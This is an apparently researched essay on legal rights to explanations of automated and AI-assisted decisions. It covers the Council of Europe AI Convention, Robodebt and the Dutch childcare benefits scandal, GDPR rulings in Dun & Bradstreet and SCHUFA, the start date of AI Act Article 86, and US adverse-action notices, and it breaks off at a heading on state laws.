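Outside experts can sometimes find what the parties miss. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency group, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks eligibility for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had already found that BOSCO was refusing some people who were entitled to the discount. The case shows that expert access need not be confidential, at least when the program applies published rules and is not used to detect fraud.

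### The Council of Europe's AI Convention

The Council of Europe has written a similar standard into a treaty, under which people should receive enough information to contest a decision. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the Convention creates no new human rights and is meant to make existing ones effective where AI is involved.

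Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the context and risk. The explanatory report makes explainability "subject to technical feasibility" and acknowledges that even designers often cannot trace the precise path to an output. It also directs governments to balance transparency against privacy, trade secrets and national security. An explanation might only list the factors the system takes into account, which would not have told Louis whether her voucher helped her.

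Article 14, on remedies, is more demanding. If a system can significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that relevant information about it is recorded and, where appropriate, given to the people affected. The information must be enough for them to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, such as human review and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Each government decides what counts as a significant effect or a substantially informed decision, so Article 14 could apply to a benefits program in one country but not to the same program in another.

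The Convention binds governments, and covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government must address the risks by either applying the Convention's principles to those companies or taking "other appropriate measures", which the Council of Europe says can include voluntary ones. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures. Governments need not apply the Convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence.

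The Convention is not yet in force. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 20 states and the EU had signed it by late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one. It takes effect more than three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more states ratified it in December 2026, it would not be in force until April 2027.

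Courts could draw on the Framework Convention in the meantime. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis, argues that the treaty's principles can help shape how human rights standards develop. For example, a judge deciding what an effective remedy requires under the European Convention on Human Rights could cite Article 14 of the Framework Convention as evidence of what European governments consider necessary.

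## Why democratic government owes the public reasons for its use of AI

Human rights law entitles a refused visa applicant to some information about her own case. Voters who will never need a visa have a different claim on the government, because it runs the visa system in their name and they can vote it out. To judge the system, they need to know what the government uses AI for and why it thinks that use is right.

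### The argument from public reason

*Public reason* is the idea that a government should be able to justify its rules on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. A government could not, for example, justify compelling atheists to do something on the grounds that Catholic doctrine requires it, even if the doctrine were true. The philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its best-known modern form.

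Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies the idea of public reason to algorithms. Any organisation that automates decisions takes a position on disputed questions of evidence and value, often without saying so. For example, women may drive more carefully than men on average, but being a woman does not cause careful driving, so a careful man could reasonably object if an insurer charged him more because of his sex. Giving reasons becomes a formality if the organisation's standards always prevail in such disputes, but if the individual's always prevail, anyone can veto an accurate and fair system. Binns therefore wants organisations to justify their systems using principles that both sides share.

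Officials at every level of a democratic government must be able to give reasons to the people they answer to. Suppose a program stops a woman's disability benefit and nobody in the department can say why. The caseworker cannot explain the decision to her. The minister cannot tell parliament whether the program applied the law or a criterion of its own, and voters don't know whether to blame the law, the minister or the software. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, also worry that agencies using such programs will gradually shrink the part of public life that people can explain.

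Some supporters of public reason conclude that the law should require organisations to be able to explain any automated decision that affects people's rights or welfare. Binns is more cautious. If an agency can say only that a neural network produced a decision, the public may conclude that the agency has failed to justify it. But sometimes a system's goal matters more than how it reaches each output.

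Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), objects that Binns gives citizens too small a role. If a justification must rest on principles that nobody can reasonably reject, the public can only receive it. Whether a government should accept wrongly expelling ten students to catch one supporter of terrorism is a political question, and Pamuk wants officials to give answers that their opponents can challenge. Pamuk's view seems to describe democratic politics better, but officials owe the public reasons on either view.

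### Can a legislature authorise an opaque tool?

An agency may still owe the public reasons for using an opaque program after a parliament has openly debated it, examined its test results and passed a law allowing its use. One objection is that further reasons are redundant because voters can punish the politicians responsible. In reply to a version of this objection, Binns argues that lawmakers cannot foresee how every system will develop. For instance, a breach of discrimination law may become apparent only when the agency has to account for its program.

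The strength of the objection depends on what the program decides. Suppose parliament lets the tax office use an inscrutable model to choose which returns to inspect, because the model finds undeclared income in 30% of the returns it picks, compared with 10% of returns picked at random. An official then works out what each taxpayer owes from her records. Parliament's reasons are a good justification for this arrangement. They would not justify letting the model also set the tax bill, because nobody could show that the bill followed from the tax rates parliament chose.

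Authorisation also does not guarantee that the public will accept a system. In 2020 the UK government cancelled A-level exams, which largely decide university places, because of Covid-19. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to calculate grades from each school's past results and the ranking of its pupils. Pamuk points out that the education secretary had authorised the algorithm, which followed clear rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. Yet almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. After protests the government abandoned the grades within days. The head of Ofqual and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts.

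The government had explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation by keeping results close to past averages. People understood this and saw that bright pupils at weak schools were getting lower grades because of earlier pupils' results. They rejected the policy as unfair, by a standard that no statute contained. The case supports Pamuk's view that reasons should be open to political attack, although the attack came only after students had received their grades.

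### Explaining an output and justifying a rule

Explaining how a system reached an output is different from justifying that output, which means telling people why it is right to treat them that way. Pamuk illustrates the difference with "Catch and Revoke", a US policy announced in March 2025 that uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. An accurate explanation might tell a student which phrase cost her the visa. Other students would then avoid the phrase, and the government would gain power over their speech without having defended the policy. To judge the policy, the public would need to know how the developers defined support for terrorism, whether the tool affects some nationalities more than others, and how the government weighs wrongful revocations against missed threats.

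Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and argue that people can trust a reliable model with a good justification even if nobody can explain it. They compare the model's critics to an appeal court, which reviews whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually led the judge to the decision. They also show that a system can be fully explained and still be indefensible. In their example, a program for allocating donated organs is otherwise fair and simple enough for everyone to understand, but nobody who understands it should trust it because it lowers a patient's chances if she drives a red sports car.

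The comparison with an appeal court works for a system as a whole but less well for a single decision. A trial judge has written an opinion applying the law to one defendant's facts, so the appeal court has reasoning to review. When an opaque program stops a benefit, an official who writes the reasons afterwards may be defending a decision the program made on other grounds. Voters mainly need the justification for the system: what it is for, what errors it makes and who bears them. The person affected by a decision also needs enough explanation to check that the agency applied the justified rule to her.

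Voters also need evidence, because without it a justification may be no more than a statement of good intentions. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) proposes that organisations disclose a system's goal and a measure of how far the system achieves it. Even plentiful evidence may not reach the public. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool to score the risk to children referred to its protection service. The county published its methods and commissioned outside evaluations, which Pamuk calls commendable and rare. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was racially biased. In Pamuk's account, officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

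### Robodebt

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that a government can do great harm with a calculation anyone can follow. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary of the later inquiry. The scheme divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with the income they had reported while claiming welfare.

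Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in half a year of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half.

| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Income she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income the program assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |

She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the program would treat her as having hidden $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it would calculate a debt of $6,500 that she did not owe. To avoid paying, she would have to prove her real income, perhaps with payslips more than five years old.

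Although the department could have explained this output fully and accurately in two sentences, it could not have justified the rule, because the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Estimates of the number of people harmed depend on whom they include. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, about $2,000 each. Mortgage Business counts everyone against whom the government raised an unlawful debt, a total of more than 400,000 people and $1.73 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that replaced the one responsible,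 refers to more than 500,000 victims.

The most important secret was that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not lawful. The Royal Commission found that officials later misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. Welfare recipients knew none of this, and the letters they received did not clearly explain averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that many tribunal decisions against averaging did not stop the scheme. The tribunal did not publish those decisions and the government did not appeal against them, so each helped only the person who brought the case.

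Recipients, journalists and campaigners exposed the basic fault in Robodebt early. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued to rely on averaging alone until November 2019, when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. For about three years, the public knew how the calculation worked but could not stop it. Secrecy about the law prolonged the harm, and understanding the algorithm did not protect people from it. According to The Standard, the Commission's recommendations include a legal framework for automation with a clear path to review, and an end to keeping documents secret merely because officials have labelled them cabinet papers.

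### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Opacity caused more of the harm in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities wrongly treated parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. An early estimate was 26,000 parents, and the government has since recognised more. Many fell deep into debt.

From 2013 the authorities used a machine-learning model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who carried out the checks received no information about why an application had scored as high risk. So they could not notice that the model was treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Some parents who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 found that ministries had also given parliament incomplete information.

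People outside the tax authorities uncovered the scandal without access to the model. The lawyer Eva González Pérez contested cases for parents who used a childcare agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman criticised the parents' treatment in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL kept asking questions, as did two members of parliament.

A list of the factors in the model would probably have exposed the use of nationality years earlier. It would have done little to help the Eindhoven parents, whom officials had investigated as a group because of suspicions about the parents' childcare agency. It also would not have changed the strict repayment rule, which any official could have explained easily. Under that rule, a mother who received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid her own €200 share of the fees could owe the full €10,000.

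### Public registers of algorithms

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, partly in response to the scandal. In 2021, the UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing government algorithms, and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024.

A full Dutch entry gives an algorithm's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses, the role of staff in decisions and any assessment of its risks. A British record begins with a short summary for general readers. It then sets out who is responsible for the tool, why the department chose it, how it affects decisions and what could go wrong.

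Both registers started with large gaps. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024 and found only 5% of them in the register. That count included experiments and internal tools, so the gap may have been smaller for systems that affect the public. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 published records in January 2025. Both registers have grown since, but readers can't conclude that an agency has no AI system just because the register lists none.

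Little published evidence exists on who reads the registers. A benefit claimant has no reason to search for a program she has never heard of, so the most likely readers are journalists, researchers, campaigners and officials in other agencies. They often need more information than an entry contains. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal assessment of a program for detecting benefit fraud. The assessment showed that the program disproportionately selected people of some ages and nationalities.

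A register might still have helped with Robodebt if it had required officials to name the law that allowed averaging. Welfare lawyers could then have checked the answer in 2015. A description alone, such as "comparing reported income with tax records", would have sounded harmless.

Agencies can publish only what they know about their own systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out that governments often buy AI tools from private companies, which makes it even harder for the public to find out what government is doing. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose that the purchase contract specify what the supplier must make explainable, to whom and at what stage. The agency would test whether the system meets these requirements before accepting it. They have not yet tried this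 on real purchases, but an agency has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract.

### Familiar and usable reasons

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that more documents will not by themselves make people accept government by AI. He defines legitimacy sociologically, as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. On this definition, an accurate and well-tested system can lack legitimacy.

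Abiri recommends three principles. *Integration* means making the rules for AI in institutions whose authority to make rules people already accept, such as legislatures. *Familiarity* means giving reasons in forms that people know how to use. *Contestation* means prompt, impartial review of a decision, with a remedy if it was wrong.

His main answer to the problem of unread documents is to make them familiar. He wants "fewer documents that the public can actually use", such as a plain-language rulebook that always appears in the same place, with a record of what has changed and why. A letter refusing a benefit would use the same terms as the rulebook. His test is whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what the tool does and foresee outcomes well enough to act. Where an agency cannot explain every output, he would accept published principles, short letters of reasons for serious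 decisions and a reliable way to appeal.

Abiri draws on research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when the procedure seems fair. He also cites a survey experiment in China in which merely giving a policy legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. The finding supports his claim that legal forms affect belief, but it also suggests that a government can win acceptance for a policy that does not deserve it. Abiri recognises this risk of "legitimacy-washing" and insists that reviewers need full access to the record and that appeals must sometimes change outcomes.

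Robodebt would have failed his test of contestation even if its letters had been well written, because winning an appeal did not change the rule. The A-level grades are harder to reconcile with his account. They came from a familiar regulator under an elected minister, but the public rejected them because it thought them unfair. Familiar reasons helped people see what was wrong, which is valuable to citizens but may disappoint a government that hoped they would accept its decision.

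### AI labels and public discussion

Voters also judge a government's reasons through news and argument, some of which AI produces. EU law now requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about public affairs. Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that this serves democracy, because voters who cannot tell whether content is AI-generated cannot properly assess leaders or hold them to account.

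Kovalchuk doubts that labels on AI-generated content will be enough. Anthropic now puts an invisible watermark in text from its newer models, but warns that text without one may still come from AI. Taking a screenshot or resaving a file can remove the record of where content came from. Foreign governments that spread disinformation are beyond the EU's jurisdiction, and anyone can run a modified open model on a private computer without adding a mark. The rules therefore mostly affect people who are willing to comply, although Kovalchuk thinks they may indirectly restrict the commercial tools and platforms that hostile governments use.

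Labels also identify the origin of a claim, not its accuracy. An AI-made campaign poster may give the tax rate more accurately than a leaflet written by a candidate. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy, and labelling the messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This is a poor result if labels are meant to protect voters from persuasion, but a reasonable one if participants were judging the arguments on their merits.

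The case for labels is stronger for content presented as evidence of an event, such as a recording of a candidate taking a bribe. But labelling fake recordings does not show that unlabelled ones are genuine. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated. Journalists rebutted the claim with other photographs, video and eyewitness accounts.

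## What the law requires people to be told about automated decisions

In the EU, two laws may give someone refused a loan the right to know why. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, entitles people to an explanation of important decisions that software makes about them on its own. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions in which software only assists, although people probably cannot use that right yet. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision.

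### A €10 contract in Vienna

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, whom the courts call CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated credit assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

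Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. On that information, her credit was very good, yet the profiling behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The explanation she received apparently concerned a different result.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR. The decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. CK then asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such decisions, to act. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, so she sued again.

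The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. This included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether the GDPR required all this, and the Court of Justice replied in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

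### Neither the formula nor every step

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers had argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) set that dispute aside and described the GDPR's provisions as mainly rights to information about the process.

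The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced. It reasoned that the rights in Article 22 to give one's view of an automated decision and to contest it would not fully protect someone who did not understand the reasons for the decision.

The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation would not meet this standard. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.

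The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation in which Dun & Bradstreet told CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Suppose the operator accepted scores of 600 or more, and CK scored 560. Dun & Bradstreet might tell her that she would have scored 590 after three years at her current address instead of one, and 610 after five. She would learn roughly how much her address history mattered and how far she was from a contract, without seeing the formula.

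She would learn that her postcode had lowered her score by 80 points only if the company chose to report what happens when the postcode changes. The company could instead truthfully discuss her address history. The Court also said that the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used. This requirement limits selective explanations but does not prevent them.

The words "actually applied" address the kind of mismatch CK had found. If Dun & Bradstreet had made a separate profile of her for the operator, she was entitled to see it and to an explanation of why its result differed from the score she had received. A woman whose file wrongly lists an unpaid debt can find the error by using her right to see her data, and can then learn from the explanation whether the debt affected the result.

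### Trade secrets

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see, which can be less than the full explanation but should not be nothing. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow a country to decide the outcome in advance.

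This procedure also offers a way to check whether an explanation is true. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and CK may never be able to test her explanation against other people's scores, but a regulator with the formula can run her data through it. The regulator will do this only for people who complain, though, and that can be slow. In CK's case, which was about a contract that would have cost her €240 over two years, more than five years passed between the Austrian decision that the company had to give her an explanation and the ruling on what counted as an explanation.

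Dirutigliano and Baldini use the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity: a company's secrecy, the reader's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of a model that nobody can follow. The judgment protects people well against secrecy and technical jargon. It establishes only that complexity is no excuse for not explaining models that even their developers cannot follow. A company with such a model depends on post-hoc explanations, and if those are inaccurate, it cannot truthfully describe the principles "actually applied". This suggests that the company should not let the model decide alone, although the Court did not say so.

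### When a score counts as a decision

The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet* belongs to people affected by a decision covered by Article 22, one "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

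Credit agencies used to argue that they did not have to explain automated decisions because they made none. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told the woman her score and, in outline, how such scores work. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not explain a score that it had not calculated. Each company's position was plausible, but together they left the woman unable to get a full explanation from either.

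In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner's *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), an opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, calls this a marked tightening of Article 22 of the GDPR.

If Mary Louis had applied for her flat in Vienna, the ruling would have given her a strong case against SafeRent. The management company would not hear appeals against the score, so the score appears to have decided her application.

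Other cases will be harder, because the Court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused applicants with low scores almost every time. If a loan officer instead reads each file and refuses 60 of every 100 low scorers, the bank can argue that the score was one consideration among several. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an essay from a Dutch research programme, gives the example of software that selects benefit claimants for fraud investigations. Officials then investigate and decide, so in most such cases Article 22 does not apply.

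An organisation might therefore try to avoid explaining its decisions by adding a person to the process. A token reviewer is not enough because, as Wendehorst and Dorffner point out, the person must have the training and authority to depart from the software's proposal. But before the SCHUFA ruling, many lawyers thought that Article 22 did not apply if the reviewer met this test, even if she trusted the software too much and nearly always agreed with it.

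### How the AI Act passes information along

The AI Act also covers the earlier stages, because an employer cannot explain a ranking of job applicants if the software's developer never told it what the ranking measures. The Act imposes duties on the provider and on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank or a public agency. The strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which are used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, or as safety components of regulated products.

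| Provision | Who informs whom | What they must say | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | How accurate the high-risk system is, where it fails and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer informs the person affected | That it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about her | 2 December 2027 |
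| Article 50 | Provider or deployer informs users and audiences | That they are dealing with AI, or that AI made the content | 2 August 2026, with extra time for marking by older systems |
| Article 86 | Deployer informs the person affected | What part the system played and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Under Article 13, providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover known risks and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a provider can comply with this part of Article 13 even if its system has no such features. AlgoSoc suggests that a refused applicant might do better to ask a national court for these instructions, the technical documentation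 and the system's logs than to rely on Article 86.

Article 50 covers far more systems, including many that are not high-risk. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions for detecting and investigating crime (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic content. Providers whose generators were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add them. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that, under European Commission guidelines from July, a notice buried in terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders.

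These notices do little to help someone contest a refusal. A loan applicant might be told that the chatbot taking the application is a program and still know nothing about the separate program that scores the application.

### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's online text, places this right under "Remedies". The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations, and Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense.

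Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR does not. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" a system's output, which one of the Act's recitals narrows to decisions based mainly on that output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that lawmakers must have meant to add something to Article 22 of the GDPR, so they include any use of the output that could materially influence the decision. On their reading, a bank would have to explain a loan decision even if a loan officer had carefully reviewed the system's output. AlgoSoc adds that Article 86 can cover systems that process no personal data, to which the GDPR does not apply.

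The organisation that made the decision must also give the explanation. In Louis's case, an explanation of SafeRent's score alone would have left out the management company's threshold. If Article 86 covers tenant screening, the management company would have to explain both the part the score played and why 324 was too low. That coverage is uncertain. The Act's list does not name tenant screening, but it includes assessments of creditworthiness, and a score based largely on credit history might count as one.

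The list limits which decisions Article 86 covers. It includes pricing for life and health insurance but not car insurance, so a driver has no claim under Article 86 if an insurer uses an algorithm to charge them more. The credit scoring category excludes AI that detects financial fraud. Article 86 itself excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

Article 86 applies to a listed use only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so someone refused by software without human involvement will usually rely on the GDPR.

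Article 6(3) also lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant danger to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it only prepares files for a human assessor. AlgoSoc fears that companies will use this exemption to avoid explaining their systems. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that a provider's valid exemption removes the right to an explanation, but that a deployer cannot avoid giving one by claiming to have used a high-risk system only in a minor way. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Profiling includes evaluating someone's finances, behaviour or performance at work, as most of the programs that applicants worry about do.

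The Act's penalties are another weakness. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Those fines do not cover breaches of Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The EU planned to apply its rules for listed high-risk uses of AI from 2 August 2026. Technical standards were late, so lawmakers postponed the rules in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They published it on 24 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

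The amendment left a puzzling mismatch between the start dates of Article 86 and the rules on high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new wording of Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates. For listed uses, Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, now applies from 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the duty to supply instructions and the deployer's duty to notify people. Article 86, in Chapter IX, has no start date of its own, so it falls under the general rule that the Act applies from 2 August 2026.

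Taken literally, this means that a refused borrower can already demand an explanation. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August as the start date for every remaining provision that the amendment did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also treats the general date as unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. Neither mentions Article 86. A borrower's lawyer could add that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the amendment did not postpone the annex.

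On the other reading, Article 86 already applies, but there are not yet any systems for it to cover. It covers only high-risk systems, and a listed system becomes high-risk through Article 6, which is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The Commission took this view in December 2025 in slides for national governments, which are included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It wrote that provisions such as Article 86 "may already apply" but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides do not bind any court, and they concerned the Commission's original proposal, under which the start date would have depended on when standards were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, but they still postponed Article 6, so the argument also applies to the final text.

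The Commission's reading seems stronger. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most commentators already apply the exemptions in Article 6 to Article 86, which makes sense only if Article 86 depends on Article 6. Article 111 also supports this reading. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III starts to apply in December 2027, unless the systems' design later changes significantly. As worded, this exemption covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, so operators of the listed systems in use today are exempt from Article 86 too.

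That exemption could continue after the delay ends. A bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it might not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The GDPR continues to apply in the meantime, as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* notes for recruitment, where Article 22 still covers fully automated rejections. But people whom an official or manager refused after looking at a score are left without a right. ActuIA also reports that only eight of the 27 member states had named their national authority under the AI Act by March 2026, so even a clear right might have been hard to enforce.

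Article 11 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, cited by Dirutigliano and Baldini, gives better protection to people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers decisions that an automated system made or supported. A platform that suspends a worker's account must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, without waiting for a request, and the worker can then ask for a human review.

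### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes took effect in February 2026, generally allows organisations to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits when the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated under the Act if no human was meaningfully involved. British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but need not follow them, because both came after Brexit.

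The EU is considering changes in the same direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal would also let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Neither change would abolish the right to an explanation, but a company might use the second to refuse or delay giving one to someone like CK, by claiming that she wanted the information for a lawsuit.

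Lawmakers separated these proposals from the more urgent postponement of the AI Act. The proposals were still under negotiation in mid-June, according to the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026). The consultancy usd AG expects agreement in the first half of 2027, according to its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but people who are denied credit have long had a right to one. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant within 30 days. This *adverse-action notice* must either state the specific principal reasons for the denial or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The requirement applies however much of the decision a computer made, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding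 a human reviewer.

The federal rules require the lender to name the factors that mattered most, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying debts. The rules do not accept "you failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a reason. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention research that linked owning a dog to lower creditworthiness. If a lender's model relied heavily on dog ownership, the notice would have to say so, and the applicant could question its relevance. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons.

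The notice can be very short. Official commentary on the rules suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it lets the lender state a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how that factor counted against the applicant.

The commentary also allows lenders to choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or for all applicants. The points in the example below are invented.

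| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 62 |
| Card debt | 15 | 40 | 42 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 20 | 35 |

Suppose the lender gives two reasons. Compared with people who just qualified, the applicant's largest shortfalls are in card debt (25 points) and payment history (20). Compared with all applicants, her largest shortfalls are in card debt (27) and time at her address (25). A notice based on either comparison would be accurate, but the first would lead her to check her record of late payments, while the second would give her a reason not to move. Neither would tell her how many points she needed.

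The kind of counterfactual explanation the Court of Justice described would be more useful to her. But American lenders send these notices routinely, while CK spent years in court trying to get one explanation.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover an ordinary application to rent a flat. Louis would have had to rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires a landlord who rejects someone because of a screening report to name the company that supplied it. The applicant can then obtain a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. This works well when the report includes someone else's debt by mistake, but not when the scoring method ignores housing vouchers.

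### State laws

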